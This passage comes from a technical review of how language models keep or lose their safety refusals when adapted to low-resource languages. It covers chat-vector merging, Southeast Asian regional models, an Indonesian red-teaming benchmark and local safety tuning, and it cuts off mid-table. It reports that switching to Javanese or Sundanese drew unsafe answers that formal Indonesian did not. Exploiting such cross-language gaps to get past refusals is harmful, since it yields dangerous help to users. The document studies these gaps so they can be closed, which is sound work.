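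They tested knowledge, translation and instruction-following, but not safety. The instruction test checks formal requirements, such as including a keyword or avoiding commas, so it shows only how much of the maker's post-training survives in general. The answer varied widely:

- **Averaging the weights.** Llama's score in Basque hardly changed (40.2% to 40.0%), but it fell from 58.7% to 47.9% in Galician and from 63.8% to 50.1% in Spanish. An average of two models can't include the whole chat vector, because any weight given to the language comes out of the chat model's share.
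- **Adding the weight changes.** Qwen3 8B matched or beat the original chat model in all four languages. Llama improved to 50.7% in Basque but dropped to 35.0% in Galician.
- **Dropping the smallest and largest changes first.** Llama scored a normal 61.2% on Galician multiple-choice tests but could no longer translate into Galician, with a score of 0.2 compared with 28.9 for averaging.

Valero and colleagues concluded that no merging method is best for every model and language. The Galician failure shows that a merge can destroy one ability without lowering multiple-choice scores.

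In *EstLLM*, Dorkin, Purason and colleagues (2026) followed nearly the same sequence that gave Huang and colleagues' Llama 2 model its lowest unsafe rate. They trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus 8B on a mixture that included 8.6 billion tokens of Estonian, tuned them on instructions and preferences, and added the chat vector last. The vector raised Llama's instruction-following score in Estonian from 51.7% to 61.4% and Apertus's from 46.7% to 56.1%. The Chinese results suggest that it should also have helped the models refuse harmful requests, but the team did not test this in either language.

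### Hassaniya: moving the language instead of the alignment

Ahmed (2026), in *Enemray*, worked in the opposite direction on Hassaniya, the Arabic variety spoken in Mauritania. Ahmed trained adapters on Google's Gemma 4 E4B base model, using only 20.9 million tokens of text, and then moved the resulting weight change to the chat model at 0.7 strength:

$$\theta_{new} = \theta_{chat} + 0.7\,(\theta_{Hassaniya} - \theta_{base})$$

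At full strength, this merge would be identical to adding the chat vector to the Hassaniya-trained base model. Reducing the language change to 0.7 keeps all of Google's alignment but gives the model less of the new language, whereas reducing the chat vector does the opposite. In the toy example, a language change of 0.7 would give a refusal score of 0.72 and a language score of 0.2, compared with 0.6 and 0.5 at full strength. The adapters changed only the first ten and last two of the model's 42 layers, so the merge left the other 30 as Google had trained them.

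The chat model's refusals probably survived the merge, but Ahmed then fine-tuned all 42 layers on 46,532 conversations, nearly all of them in or about Hassaniya. To limit forgetting, the mixture included 273 conversations that replayed the original model's behaviour in areas such as reasoning, coding and following instructions. Ahmed doesn't list refusals among these areas. If this stage works like other ordinary fine-tuning, it could have weakened any refusals that the merge preserved.

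Ahmed lists safety among the behaviours the project aimed to preserve but never measured it. The evaluation covered translation, error detection and general abilities. General abilities declined somewhat, with correct solutions to coding problems falling from 88.4% to 74.4% and accuracy on school maths staying at about 95% of its original level. Licensing restrictions on the training data kept Ahmed from releasing the model, so outside researchers can't test its refusals either.

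### Conditions for using the method

A chat vector is a list of changes to particular weights, so it is only meaningful for a model in which those weights still serve roughly the same functions. In practice, the language-trained model and the chat model need to descend from the same base, though some distance is tolerable. According to *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing* (2025), adding the chat vector from the 70B version of Llama 3 to the newer Llama 3.1 base model gave about 95% of the performance of Meta's own Llama 3.1 chat model. That figure is an average, and performance on refusals could have dropped more.

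A team can also choose whose alignment to add. Huang and colleagues extracted vectors from Tulu 2 and Xwin, two chat models that outside groups had built on Llama 2. Models given these vectors scored 6.85 and 7.28 on everyday Chinese questions, close to the 7.03 with Meta's vector. Huang and colleagues did not report unsafe rates for these models, and a vector from a chat model with weak safety training adds few refusals.

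Long language training might strain the relationship between the models. Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Potential of Model Merging for Low-Resource Languages*, taught Llama 2 7B seven languages, including Tamil, Tibetan and Uyghur. They merged each result with an English instruction-tuned model using TIES, a method for resolving conflicts between weight changes:

1. Keep only the largest changes from each model.
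2. For each weight, add the two changes and note whether the sum is positive or negative.
3. Discard any change with the opposite sign and average what remains.

Merging beat ordinary instruction tuning in six of the seven languages. In Bengali it lost its advantage somewhere between 10 and 14 billion tokens of training. By then the weight changes from language training had grown larger, so the merge kept them in more of the places where the two models conflicted and discarded more of the instruction-tuned model. Refusals could disappear in the same way if they depend on a small set of weights. However, Tao and colleagues didn't test safety, and they had tuned the English model they merged for tasks such as reading and maths.

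Plain addition discards nothing and may still work after longer training. Dorkin and colleagues trained on 47.9 billion tokens in total, and adding the chat vector still raised instruction-following by about ten points. A group with 500 million words of text, like the Basque group, would stay below the amount of training at which Tao and colleagues saw problems.

A team needs the weights of both the maker's base model and its chat model to compute the vector. If the maker publishes only the chat model, the team has to use the chat-first order or choose a different model.

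The developer adds the vector number by number, so the two models' weight matrices must have the same shape. Expanding the vocabulary for a new script, as Yamaguchi and colleagues did for ElChat, enlarges the model's input and output matrices. Huang and colleagues had this problem with Breeze, a Traditional Chinese model based on Mistral 7B, so they left out those two matrices and added the rest of the vector at half strength. The resulting model scored 7.77 on everyday questions, compared with 7.34 for Breeze's own chat version. They reported no safety results for it, so nobody knows whether it still refuses harmful requests when those matrices are left out.

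The coefficient that works best for the language may not be best for safety. Sarasua and colleagues tried nine values from 0 to 1 for Basque. A coefficient of 1 gave the most correct answers, while 0.6 made the model best at predicting Basque text and raised its share of well-formed answers from 79% to 88%. They didn't measure safety at 0.6. A team that chose 0.6 to get better Basque might lose a large share of the refusals, as happened with Chinese-LLaMA at 0.5.

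Varying the strength by layer could in principle reduce this trade-off, but the size of a weight change is a poor guide to its importance. Sarasua and colleagues found that Meta's post-training had changed Llama 3.1 8B most in the attention weights and the later layers. In the models that Zong and colleagues studied, feed-forward weights transferred refusals best, and layers 8–11 were the most useful block. Keeping only the largest parts of the vector might therefore discard the parts that best transfer refusals.

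A separate safety vector would let a team strengthen refusals without adding more of the maker's English habits. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, added one to models that had become less safe during fine-tuning on tasks that included following instructions in Chinese and Hindi. Harmful answers fell from 18.6% to 5.1% in models trained with small added components, and from 9.2% to 1.5% in models trained in full, with little loss on the tasks. This was ordinary fine-tuning, which changes the weights less than a long run on raw text does.

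Of the teams that taught a model a new language, only Huang and colleagues measured unsafe answers at more than one strength of the added alignment. Testing more strengths would take little compute, because each one requires some arithmetic and no training. With 100 harmful prompts in each of two languages, testing nine strengths would mean grading 1,800 answers, and a team could have people check the answers from the two or three best strengths by hand.

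## What deployed regional models show

Public programmes, universities and companies have built regional models for general use. Their technical reports show which order developers choose, and one outside team has sent harmful requests in Indonesian to four of the finished models. These results reveal less about the effect of the order than the Chinese and Basque experiments do, because the developers used different data and amounts of training, and often started from different makers' models.

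### How the developers built them

Sailor2 (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a family of models for 13 Southeast Asian languages, was built base-first. The team started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models and inserted extra layers, which turned the 7B model into an 8B one. The new layers gave the model room to store what it learned without overwriting its English and Chinese. The team then trained it on 500 billion tokens, 400 billion of them in the region's languages.

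To teach Sailor2 to chat, its developers used GPT-4o to translate UltraChat, a general English instruction dataset, which gave them 4.8 million examples. They also preference-tuned it, first on translated comparisons between answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct, and then on Sailor2's own answers, scored by a reward model. None of these is a safety dataset, though the Llama answers may include some refusals.

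One of the team's filters may have removed refusals. For a second round of instruction tuning, the team favoured answers that a reward model rated highly and to which Sailor2 assigned low probability. Their example of a low-rated answer is a one-line apology in reply to a request for a toxic statement. This is a single example, and the apology could also be read as the requested statement. But if the reward model generally gave short refusals low scores, few would have reached the second round.

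Dou and colleagues evaluated the base model on standard benchmarks, compared the chat model with GPT-4, and tested its knowledge of regional food and traditions. Their standard tests missed that an early version used too many emojis. When they noticed the problem, they collected prompts that triggered emojis and used them to check their fixes. They could have checked for missing refusals in the same way, with a short list of harmful requests.

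AI Singapore, a national research programme, used both orders for version 3 of its SEA-LION models. In *SEA-LION*, Ng, Nguyen and colleagues started one model from the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and the other from the base version of Gemma 2 9B. A later passage in the paper implies that both started from chat models, but the description of the training names the Gemma base model. Each model was allotted 200 billion training tokens, 55% in Southeast Asian languages, 25% in English and 20% in code.

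For the Llama version, this was more than ten times as much training as Sainz and colleagues gave their Basque models. The model's score on a test of English instruction-following fell from 77 to about 59, even though the team used a low learning rate and a quarter of the text was English. Its refusals may have weakened too, but neither of the benchmark suites that Ng and colleagues used measures them. The team then repaired the model in six steps:

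1. Tune it on 9.5 million instructions, mostly in English and about maths, code and reasoning.
2. Tune it on 7.3 million more, including 5 million in Southeast Asian languages that chat models from Google and Alibaba had generated.
3. Merge the results of both steps into the language-trained model.
4. Merge in Meta's original chat model and two other chat models from the Llama family.
5. Preference-tune the result for helpfulness.
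6. Merge once more, using Meta's chat model as the starting point.

The finished model scored 80 on the instruction-following test, slightly above Meta's original. The Gemma version went through a similar sequence, including a merge with Google's chat model. Each model therefore received some of its original developer's alignment after it had learned the languages, and the Gemma version is close to the chat-vector route. The paper names no safety dataset for either model.

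AI Singapore's newer models also combine routes. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes two models built on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 family. The 30B model started from a base model. The 120B model's starting point is unclear because the text names a checkpoint without "Base" in its name, while the table of training settings lists the base version. At the end, AI Singapore merged both models with NVIDIA's post-trained models.

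Before that merge, they trained each model with a larger NVIDIA model as its teacher. The student model writes a response, and the teacher scores it token by token. Training then reduces the reverse KL divergence between the two models at each position:

$$\sum_v p_\theta(v)\,\log\frac{p_\theta(v)}{p_T(v)}$$

Here *p_θ*(*v*) is the probability that the student gives to next token *v*, and *p_T*(*v*) is the teacher's probability. The developers use only the teacher's most probable tokens. The loss is large when the student gives high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. If the teacher would refuse a request, it gives a low probability to the opening words of a compliant answer. The student could therefore learn to refuse without written safety examples, but only if the training prompts include harmful requests. The prompts came from AI Singapore's general instruction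 data, and the report doesn't mention harmful requests among them.

GaMS3, a 12B model for Slovene, is a base-first model trained on few safety examples. Vreš, Arčon and colleagues (*Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language*, 2026) trained the Gemma 3 12B base model on about 140 billion tokens of Slovene, English, Croatian, Bosnian and Serbian. They then tuned it on general instructions and, in a final stage, on 88,126 chat examples and 459 safety examples with human-written prompts, so about one in 190 examples in that stage concerned safety. The team skipped preference tuning because they had no Slovene preference data.

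All 459 safety examples went into training, leaving none for testing. The evaluation covered general benchmarks, translation and a public site where Slovene speakers compare answers, so it doesn't show whether the safety examples worked.

A problem with the team's chat data suggests that a few hundred examples can have an effect. In early training, the model often called itself Qwen, because a Qwen model had written the original English answers. The team found 694 conversations that mentioned the name, fewer than 1% of the total, and regenerated the responses. Those few conversations had apparently been enough to teach the model the wrong name. But giving a name is a much narrower habit than recognising and refusing all kinds of harmful requests.

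The origins of two other models in the Indonesian test are less certain. According to *OpenSeal* (2026), the developers of SeaLLMs v3 trained only a small set of weights that they had identified as specific to each language, then merged the single-language models into one. This should change a model's other behaviour less than training all its weights, but the description doesn't establish whether they started from a base or a chat model. *OpenSeal* also gives Llama 2 8B as the origin of a SEA-LION model, which conflicts with Ng and colleagues' own account, so developers' reports are a safer guide to models' origins. For SahabatAI, an Indonesian model, the name of the released checkpoint suggests continued pretraining on Gemma 2 9B but doesn't show which version was used.

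The table summarises these recipes and adds the Chichewa and Hassaniya models from earlier sections. "None named" means that the developers name no safety dataset when describing their data, although their general instruction data may still contain refusals.

| Model | Starting checkpoint | Route | Safety data | Developers' safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sailor2 8B | Qwen2.5 7B base, with added layers | Base-first | None named | None listed |
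| SEA-LION v3, Llama | Llama 3.1 8B chat | Chat-first, then merges with maker's chat model | None named | None listed |
| SEA-LION v3, Gemma | Gemma 2 9B base | Base-first, then merges with maker's chat model | None named | None listed |
| SEA-LION v4.8 30B | Nemotron 3 Nano base | Base-first, then merge with maker's post-trained model | None named | Recognising unsafe text |
| SEA-LION v4.8 120B | Nemotron 3 Super, version unclear | Unclear, then merge with maker's post-trained model | None named | Recognising unsafe text |
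| GaMS3 12B | Gemma 3 12B base | Base-first | 459 Slovene examples | None listed |
| SeaLLMs v3 7B | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| SahabatAI 9B | Gemma 2 9B, version unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Chichewa models | Gemma 3 base | Base-first, then 40% of chat vector | None named | Bias and toxicity, in English |
| Hassaniya model | Gemma 4 E4B base | Language change added to maker's chat model | None named | None |

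Six of these ten models combine language training with the maker's own post-trained weights, usually through a merge at or near the end. Only one, the Llama version of SEA-LION v3, definitely started from a chat model. Developers seem to merge mainly to recover general abilities. Ng and colleagues, for example, wanted to limit forgetting and restore helpfulness, and any refusals that also came back were a side effect.

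### Recognising harmful text and refusing to produce it

Southeast Asian developers often report results on SEA-HELM, a benchmark suite with a public leaderboard and a category called Safety. According to *SEA-HELM* (2025), the category began with a single task, detecting toxic text in Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese and Filipino. The updated suite used for SEA-LION v4.8 tests whether a model can identify culturally inappropriate prompts and responses. These tasks measure how well a model recognizes such text, so a high Safety score doesn't mean that the model refuses harmful requests.

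A model may classify a request as harmful and still fulfil it when a user makes it. Similarly, the chat models that Aziz and colleagues tested could detect harm without refusing. Teaching a model a language could therefore raise its Safety score without making its answers any safer.

The gap matters more as the models improve. The 120B version of SEA-LION v4.8 scored 31.4 overall in Burmese and 56.4 in Tamil, compared with 5.0 and 21.8 for NVIDIA's model. Harmful Burmese requests that used to produce nonsense may now get usable answers, and the Safety score wouldn't show this change.

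### A test of ten models in Indonesian

Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) tested models' answers directly in *IndoSafety*. They translated two English collections of harmful prompts, edited the translations by hand, and replaced foreign names and references with Indonesian ones. They also wrote 321 prompts about Indonesian subjects such as ethnic and religious tensions, historical disputes and regional separatism. They used a language model to expand these to 1,042 and checked the results by hand. The full collection contains 2,514 prompts in formal Indonesian.

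They machine-translated 500 of these into colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau, and native speakers corrected the translations. They reported results for the 500 separately, so the main results below cover the other 2,014 prompts. With that many prompts, chance differences between samples would move a rate by only about two points in either direction.

GPT-4o graded each answer with a set of yes-or-no questions, and an answer counted as unsafe if it got even one "yes". The table includes results for malicious uses, which cover illegal acts, unethical behaviour and disinformation campaigns. This category is closest to the refusal tests in earlier sections and accounts for 226 of the 2,014 prompts.

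| Model | Unsafe, all prompts | Unsafe, malicious uses | Average answer (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sailor2 8B | 36.7% | 28.3% | 2,150 |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 24.4% | 10.6% | 888 |
| Qwen2.5 7B chat | 21.1% | 6.2% | 691 |
| SahabatAI 9B | 19.3% | 5.3% | 508 |
| SEA-LION v3 | 13.3% | 2.7% | 1,115 |
| GPT-4o | 11.6% | 3.1% | 744 |
| Qwen2.5 14B chat | 11.4% | 3.5% | 635 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 8.6% | under 1% | 729 |
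| SeaLLMs v3 7B | 8.5% | 1.3% | 508 |
| Gemma 2 9B chat | 5.2% | 0.0% | 997 |

The overall rates depend heavily on false claims and cultural sensitivity. Prompts about misinformation and Indonesian subjects make up 57% of the 2,014 prompts but produced between 70% and 92% of each model's unsafe answers. For misinformation, GPT-4o checked whether an answer contained false or unsupported claims and whether it covered a subject best left to a doctor or lawyer. For some prompts about the supernatural, it checked whether the answer made claims without explaining that science hasn't confirmed them. A model can fail these checks because it lacks knowledge, even if it reliably refuses to help with a crime.

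Sailor2's high unsafe rate could be partly due to the length of its answers, which were about twice as long as any other model's and so had more room for false statements. But among the other nine models, length and unsafe rate are almost unrelated, and Gemma's fairly long answers were the safest. Sailor2 also had the highest unsafe rate for malicious uses, where factual mistakes matter less. It gave unsafe answers to about 64 of the 226 prompts, compared with 24 for Llama, the next highest.

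The low rates are harder to interpret because Azmi and colleagues didn't measure false refusals. SeaLLMs gave short answers and few unsafe ones, which could reflect either good judgement or frequent refusals of anything sensitive. SahabatAI's answers were equally short on average but more than twice as likely to be unsafe, so short answers alone don't make a model safe.

GPT-4o was both the grader and one of the models tested. The researchers warn that it may have scored its own answers too highly and missed cultural nuances. Any bias towards its own answers matters less for comparisons between two open models, unless GPT-4o systematically gave one model's style higher scores.

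### Regional models and their makers' chat models

A regional model's rate is most informative when compared with that of the chat model the base model's developer built from the same base. For SEA-LION, the comparison depends on which version Azmi and colleagues tested, and their paper is inconsistent about this. Its results table lists a 9B model, which would be the Gemma version, but a footnote gives the checkpoint as Llama-SEA-LION-v3-8B-IT.

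The footnote is probably right, because a checkpoint name identifies the model the researchers would have downloaded, while a size in a table is easy to mistype. Ng and colleagues make the same slip in their own paper, once calling the finished Llama model "9B". The table below still includes both possibilities because they lead to opposite conclusions.

| Regional model | Maker's chat model | All prompts, regional vs maker | Malicious uses, regional vs maker |
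|---|---|---|---|
| Sailor2 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | 36.7% vs 21.1% | 28.3% vs 6.2% |
| SahabatAI 9B | Gemma 2 9B | 19.3% vs 5.2% | 5.3% vs 0.0% |
| SEA-LION v3, if Llama | Llama 3.1 8B | 13.3% vs 24.4% | 2.7% vs 10.6% |
| SEA-LION v3, if Gemma | Gemma 2 9B | 13.3% vs 5.2% | 2.7% vs 0.0% |

Sailor2 behaves as the Chinese and Basque experiments would lead us to expect of a model trained from a base model without a safety stage. The missing safety data seems to be a large part of the problem, because Azmi and colleagues sharply reduced Sailor2's unsafe answers by retraining it on about 2,000 safety examples.

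If SEA-LION is the Llama version, a chat-first model ended up safer in Indonesian than the Meta chat model it was built from. On the malicious prompts, SEA-LION gave about 6 unsafe answers and Meta's model gave 24, a gap too wide to be chance. This would be evidence in favor of the chat-first order, since SEA-LION had gone through 200 billion tokens of continued pretraining.

The language training may explain little of SEA-LION's caution in Indonesian. Ng and colleagues merged Meta's chat model back in twice, which could have restored refusals that the training had weakened. They also tuned the model on millions of instructions from other chat models, including Gemma 2 27B. The 9B version of Gemma 2 had the lowest unsafe rate in the test. If the 27B version is as cautious in Indonesian, SEA-LION could have learned some of that caution from its answers. Better Indonesian may also have helped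 SEA-LION recognise harmful requests. The published results can't separate these explanations, because nobody has reported testing the model's refusals before and after each step.

The pairs are only weak evidence for the chat-first order. The one model that probably started from a chat model improved on its maker's chat model, while Sailor2 and SahabatAI did worse than theirs. But only Sailor2 is confirmed to have started from a base model, because SahabatAI's starting version is unclear. Other differences in what the developers did could also explain the results, including the safety content of their instructions and the merges.

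SeaLLMs, whose unsafe rate was 28 points lower than Sailor2's, is a further reason for caution. If its developers started from a base model, like Sailor2's, the gap between two base-first models would be larger than the gap between any regional model in the table and its maker's chat model. If they started from a chat model, the result would support the chat-first order. The test results therefore can't count for either order until SeaLLMs' starting checkpoint is known.

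The maker of the original model also matters. Without any regional training, the chat models from Google, Alibaba and Meta had unsafe rates between 5.2% and 24.4%. SahabatAI's rate was almost four times that of Google's chat model, but lower than those of Meta's chat model and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. Size may matter too, because Qwen2.5 14B had about half the unsafe rate of Qwen2.5 7B. A developer who compared only finished regional models could easily mistake a difference in maker or size for an effect of the order of training.

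The two SEA-LION v3 models would make a more useful comparison than most because their developers trained them on much of the same language data and instructions. Testing both alongside Meta's and Google's chat models would show how far each had moved from the safety level of the corresponding chat model. But the two also differ in who made the starting model and in the details of their merges, so the test wouldn't isolate the effect of order. To do that, the developers would also need to train from the other version, base or chat, of each starting model.

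Architecture also limits how a developer can fix a poor result. Sailor2 has layers that Qwen2.5 lacks, so Alibaba's chat vector has no values for them. A developer could add the vector to only the original layers, which have changed during 500 billion tokens of training alongside the new ones. Dou and colleagues report no such merge, and its effect on refusals is hard to predict.

### Why rates from different tests don't compare

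The prompts and grading rules differ too much to compare Sailor2's 36.7% with the 44% for the base-first Basque model, or SEA-LION's 13.3% with the 7.9% for the chat-first Chinese model. In particular, the Indonesian grader penalised false statements that the Basque graders, who looked for harmful content, might have accepted.

Adapting test prompts to a country, rather than only translating them, can change safety results. *Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts* compares direct translations of English prompts with matched versions that reflect local threats, customs and laws. The study tested four small open models in each of Japanese, Thai, Korean and Khmer. The adapted prompts drew out unsafe answers more often in all 16 combinations of model and language, by 9.3 points on average.

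That average is about as large as some of the gaps between regional models and their makers' chat models. A developer who tests a new model with translated prompts and compares the result with another team's result on locally adapted prompts could wrongly conclude that the new model is safer. The comparison is valid only if both models are tested with the same prompts and the same grader, as in Azmi and colleagues' study.

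Translated tests have been common in Indonesia too. Azmi and colleagues report that the developers of Cendol, an earlier family of Indonesian models, used 187 safety examples and evaluated the result on translations of TruthfulQA and ToxiGen. Neither benchmark measures refusals. Azmi and colleagues wanted to include Cendol in their own test but left it out because it performed too poorly on their prompts.

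### Safety in neighbouring languages

A regional model often serves people who speak several related languages, and its developers may have trained it on only some of them. Azmi and colleagues put the same 500 requests to each model in every variety that it supports. (The table omits Minangkabau, which they tested only with GPT-4o and Claude.)

| Unsafe answers | Formal Indonesian | Colloquial Indonesian | Javanese | Sundanese |
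|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sailor2 8B | 40.2% | 32.8% | 39.2% | 35.6% |
| SahabatAI 9B | 13.6% | 19.8% | 26.6% | 34.8% |
| SEA-LION v3 | 11.0% | 14.0% | 25.0% | 25.8% |
| SeaLLMs v3 7B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 14.0% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 9.2% | 10.0% | 11.0% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7.2% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 13.6% |

SahabatAI, SEA-LION and SeaLLMs were all about twice as likely to answer unsafely in Javanese as in formal Indonesian. In Sundanese, SahabatAI gave 174 unsafe answers, compared with 68 in formal Indonesian. At least 106 requests therefore received an unsafe answer in Sundanese but a safe one in formal Indonesian, so a user could often get around the model's safeguards by switching to another local language.

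The increase extended beyond false claims to the 125 malicious requests in this set. SEA-LION's unsafe rate on these requests rose from 4.8% in formal Indonesian to 13.6% in Javanese and 22.4% in Sundanese. SahabatAI's rose from 8.0% to 19.2% and 30.4%.

SEA-LION's list of supported languages includes Indonesian but not Javanese or Sundanese. The model can evidently process both well enough to give harmful answers, perhaps because they are related to Indonesian, but its refusals transfer less well. Sailor2's developers included both languages, and its unsafe rate was nearly the same in every language variety. That rate was high throughout, however, so the consistency may only mean that Sailor2 had few refusals to lose when the language changed.

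These results can't show whether regional training made the models safer or less safe in Javanese and Sundanese. Azmi and colleagues didn't test the chat models from Google, Meta or Alibaba in Javanese or Sundanese because those models don't officially support either language. The regional models therefore have no starting point for comparison in the languages where they have most to offer.

The grading is also less certain for Javanese and Sundanese. The researchers found close agreement between GPT-4o's judgements and human ones on 100 formal and 100 colloquial Indonesian prompts, but they describe no such check for the other two languages. If GPT-4o was as lenient in those languages as it was in Basque, the true unsafe rates could be even higher.

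## How far local safety tuning can restore or build safety

A base-first model's safety depends on the tuning its local developers can give it, and a chat-first model may need the same tuning to restore any safety it lost. The Indonesian study tried such tuning on Sailor2, the base-first model that had given the most unsafe answers.

### Retraining Sailor2 on Indonesian safety data

Azmi and colleagues set aside 500 of their Indonesian prompts for testing. They told GPT-4o that the other 2,014 were dangerous and asked it for answers that firmly rejected prejudice and discrimination, or that declined and explained why. They trained Sailor2's 8B chat model on four-fifths of these prompt-answer pairs, about 1,600 examples, and kept the rest for validation.

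They trained only low-rank adapters. An adapter corrects a weight matrix *W* with the product of two much thinner matrices, *A* and *B*:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

The rank *r* is the number of columns in *B* and of rows in *A*, and α scales the correction. Azmi and colleagues set *r* to 4 and α to 16. For a matrix *W* with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, *A* and *B* together have 32,000 entries, while *W* has 16 million. They trained the model on the examples for only one pass.

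The table gives the number of unsafe answers before and after this training, with GPT-4o as the grader.

| Kind of harm | Prompts | Formal Indonesian | Javanese | Sundanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 74 | 16 → 0 | 11 → 1 | 9 → 2 |
| Harm from relying on a chatbot | 38 | 20 → 8 | 20 → 9 | 19 → 9 |
| Leaks of private or sensitive information | 86 | 36 → 0 | 29 → 2 | 33 → 2 |
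| Malicious uses | 125 | 39 → 1 | 45 → 4 | 32 → 2 |
| Misinformation | 54 | 33 → 15 | 31 → 14 | 31 → 15 |
| Indonesian subjects | 123 | 57 → 11 | 60 → 15 | 54 → 15 |
| **Total** | **500** | **201 → 35** | **196 → 45** | **178 → 45** |

After a short local safety stage, the base-first model's unsafe rate in formal Indonesian fell from 40.2% to 7.0%. That was lower than the 15.0% for Alibaba's own Qwen2.5 7B chat model on the same 500 prompts, but higher than the 4.4% for Google's Gemma 2 9B.

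Every training example was in formal Indonesian, but the model's unsafe answers fell nearly as much in Javanese (77%) and Sundanese (75%) as in formal Indonesian (83%).

Such light training probably taught Sailor2 to act on what it already knew about harm, rather than teaching it much that was new. That would explain why its safety improved least on misinformation. Refusal examples can teach a model to decline to forge a document, but they can't supply the facts it gets wrong about medicine or history.

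The size of the improvement is less certain than it appears in the table. The training and test prompts came from one pool with many machine-written variations, so some test prompts probably closely resembled training prompts. GPT-4o both wrote the training answers and graded the results, which may have raised the scores of a model that had learned to answer in its style. Azmi and colleagues also used only straightforward prompts, none designed to trick the model.

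They didn't measure false refusals either, which is a serious gap because the safety set contained no harmless requests. Scores on six Indonesian benchmarks barely changed, with the largest fall from 91.7% to 90.8%, but these are multiple-choice tests, which wouldn't reveal a rise in refusals.

### Singlish, and why harmless examples matter

In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) measured false refusals in Singlish, the English creole of Singapore. They started from SEA-LION v2.1 Instruct, an 8B model descended from Llama 3. They don't say whether SEA-LION's developers began with Meta's base or chat model, but they describe the SEA-LION model as lacking explicit safety alignment.

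The researchers made prompts by putting posts from a Singaporean forum and local subreddits, some harmless and some highly toxic, into 21 conversational templates. For the unsafe prompts, they used refusals written by GPT-4o as good examples and SEA-LION's own answers as bad ones. For the safe prompts, they used SEA-LION's answers as good examples. They trained each version of the model on 25,000 examples and tested it on another 25,000 prompts, half of them unsafe.

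They compared ordinary fine-tuning with two kinds of preference tuning. DPO needs pairs of answers, so it could learn only from the unsafe prompts. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) needs only a good or bad label on each answer, so it could use the safe prompts too. Like DPO, KTO uses the log-ratio *r* between an answer's probability under the tuned model and under a frozen copy. Training raises σ(β(*r* − *z₀*)) for good answers and σ(β(*z₀* − *r*)) for bad ones, where the reference point *z₀* measures how far the tuned model has drifted from the copy overall.

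| Training | Toxic answers to unsafe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts | Refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| KTO | 5.5% | 76.5% | 3.4% |
| DPO | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then KTO on unsafe prompts only | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |

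Fine-tuning alone produced most of the increase in refusals. Preference tuning raised the refusal rate by only about one percentage point more, and its side effects depended almost entirely on the data. With KTO as the second stage, leaving safe prompts out of the training data raised false refusals from 1.0% to 30.6%. A team that collects only harmful requests and refusals will probably see a similar rise, whatever algorithm it uses.

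Toxic answers from Lim and colleagues' best model fell from 50.5% to 8.7%, a reduction of 83%. Lim and colleagues report a 99% reduction, and the 2026 systematic review of safety work in low-resource languages repeats that figure, but 99.6% is the model's refusal rate, not its reduction in toxicity. The true reduction may be larger than 83%, because if the model refused 99.6% of the unsafe prompts, nearly all of the answers flagged as toxic must also have been refusals. The toxicity classifier may have flagged refusals because they repeated offensive words.

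The best model lost little general ability, scoring about 3% lower on average than the original SEA-LION on a set of English benchmarks. The 1.0% false refusal rate is probably an underestimate, because the safe prompts came from ordinary posts and weren't designed to sound harmful. The training and test prompts also all came from the same forums and templates.

### How far the effect carries to other languages

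Safety tuning had already spread between languages in an early project. In *AURORA-M*, Nakamura, Mishra and colleagues (2024) trained StarCoderPlus, a 15B model built largely for code, on 435 billion more tokens of English, Finnish, Hindi, Japanese, Vietnamese and code. They then tuned it on about 5,000 pairs of harmful requests and safe answers, most of them in English. GPT-4 drafted many of the answers, but most of its drafts were one-line apologies, so the team had its own model expand them and then edited the results by hand.

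The team wrote 40 harmful prompts in English and translated them into six other languages. Four volunteers from the team scored each answer −2 if it was harmful, 1 if it was harmless but unhelpful, and 2 if it was both harmless and helpful. This is more informative than a plain refusal rate because a model that refuses everything gets only half the maximum score. Scores rose in all the languages the project had targeted and in German, which it hadn't. However, 40 prompts per language is a small test, and the people scoring the answers had helped build the model.

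These successes came in languages the models had trained on. Sailor2 had seen Javanese and Sundanese text before its safety tuning, and Aurora-M had trained on billions of tokens in each of its target languages. In a systematic review, Lemofouet and colleagues identify pretraining coverage as the main bottleneck. They cite 2024 work by Shen and colleagues, who found that alignment methods mainly improve safety in languages a model saw often during pretraining. If that is right, safety tuning in one language can protect users of another only if the model already knows both fairly well.

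This favours teaching the language before doing any local safety tuning, which a team can do whether it starts from a chat model or a base model. Local safety tuning may help less in languages with very little text. The review concludes that alignment brings only marginal gains where pretraining coverage is missing, and that researchers have barely tested these methods on African languages. A team working on Wolof or Hausa can't assume it would get Sailor2's results from the same number of examples.

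The review also covers two studies in which data quality mattered more than quantity. For Hindi, 40,000 carefully filtered translations worked as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. In the other study, researchers trained open models to imitate refusals by OpenAI's o1-mini in several languages, which raised the success rate of attacks by up to 16.6 points. They traced the increase to ambiguous refusals of borderline requests, and filtering those out made it smaller.

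### How many examples a team needs

The clearest measurements come from English. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 7B on 20,000 general instructions mixed with 50 to 1,000 safety examples. They tested the resulting models on 700 harmful prompts, using a scoring model to rate harm from 0 to 4, and on SALAD-Bench, counting unsafe answers to prompts strengthened with attack techniques.

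The safety examples were chosen in several ways. The table compares picking them at random with taking only clear refusals, in equal numbers from each category of harm.

| Safety examples | Harm score, random | Unsafe under attack, random | Unsafe under attack, balanced refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
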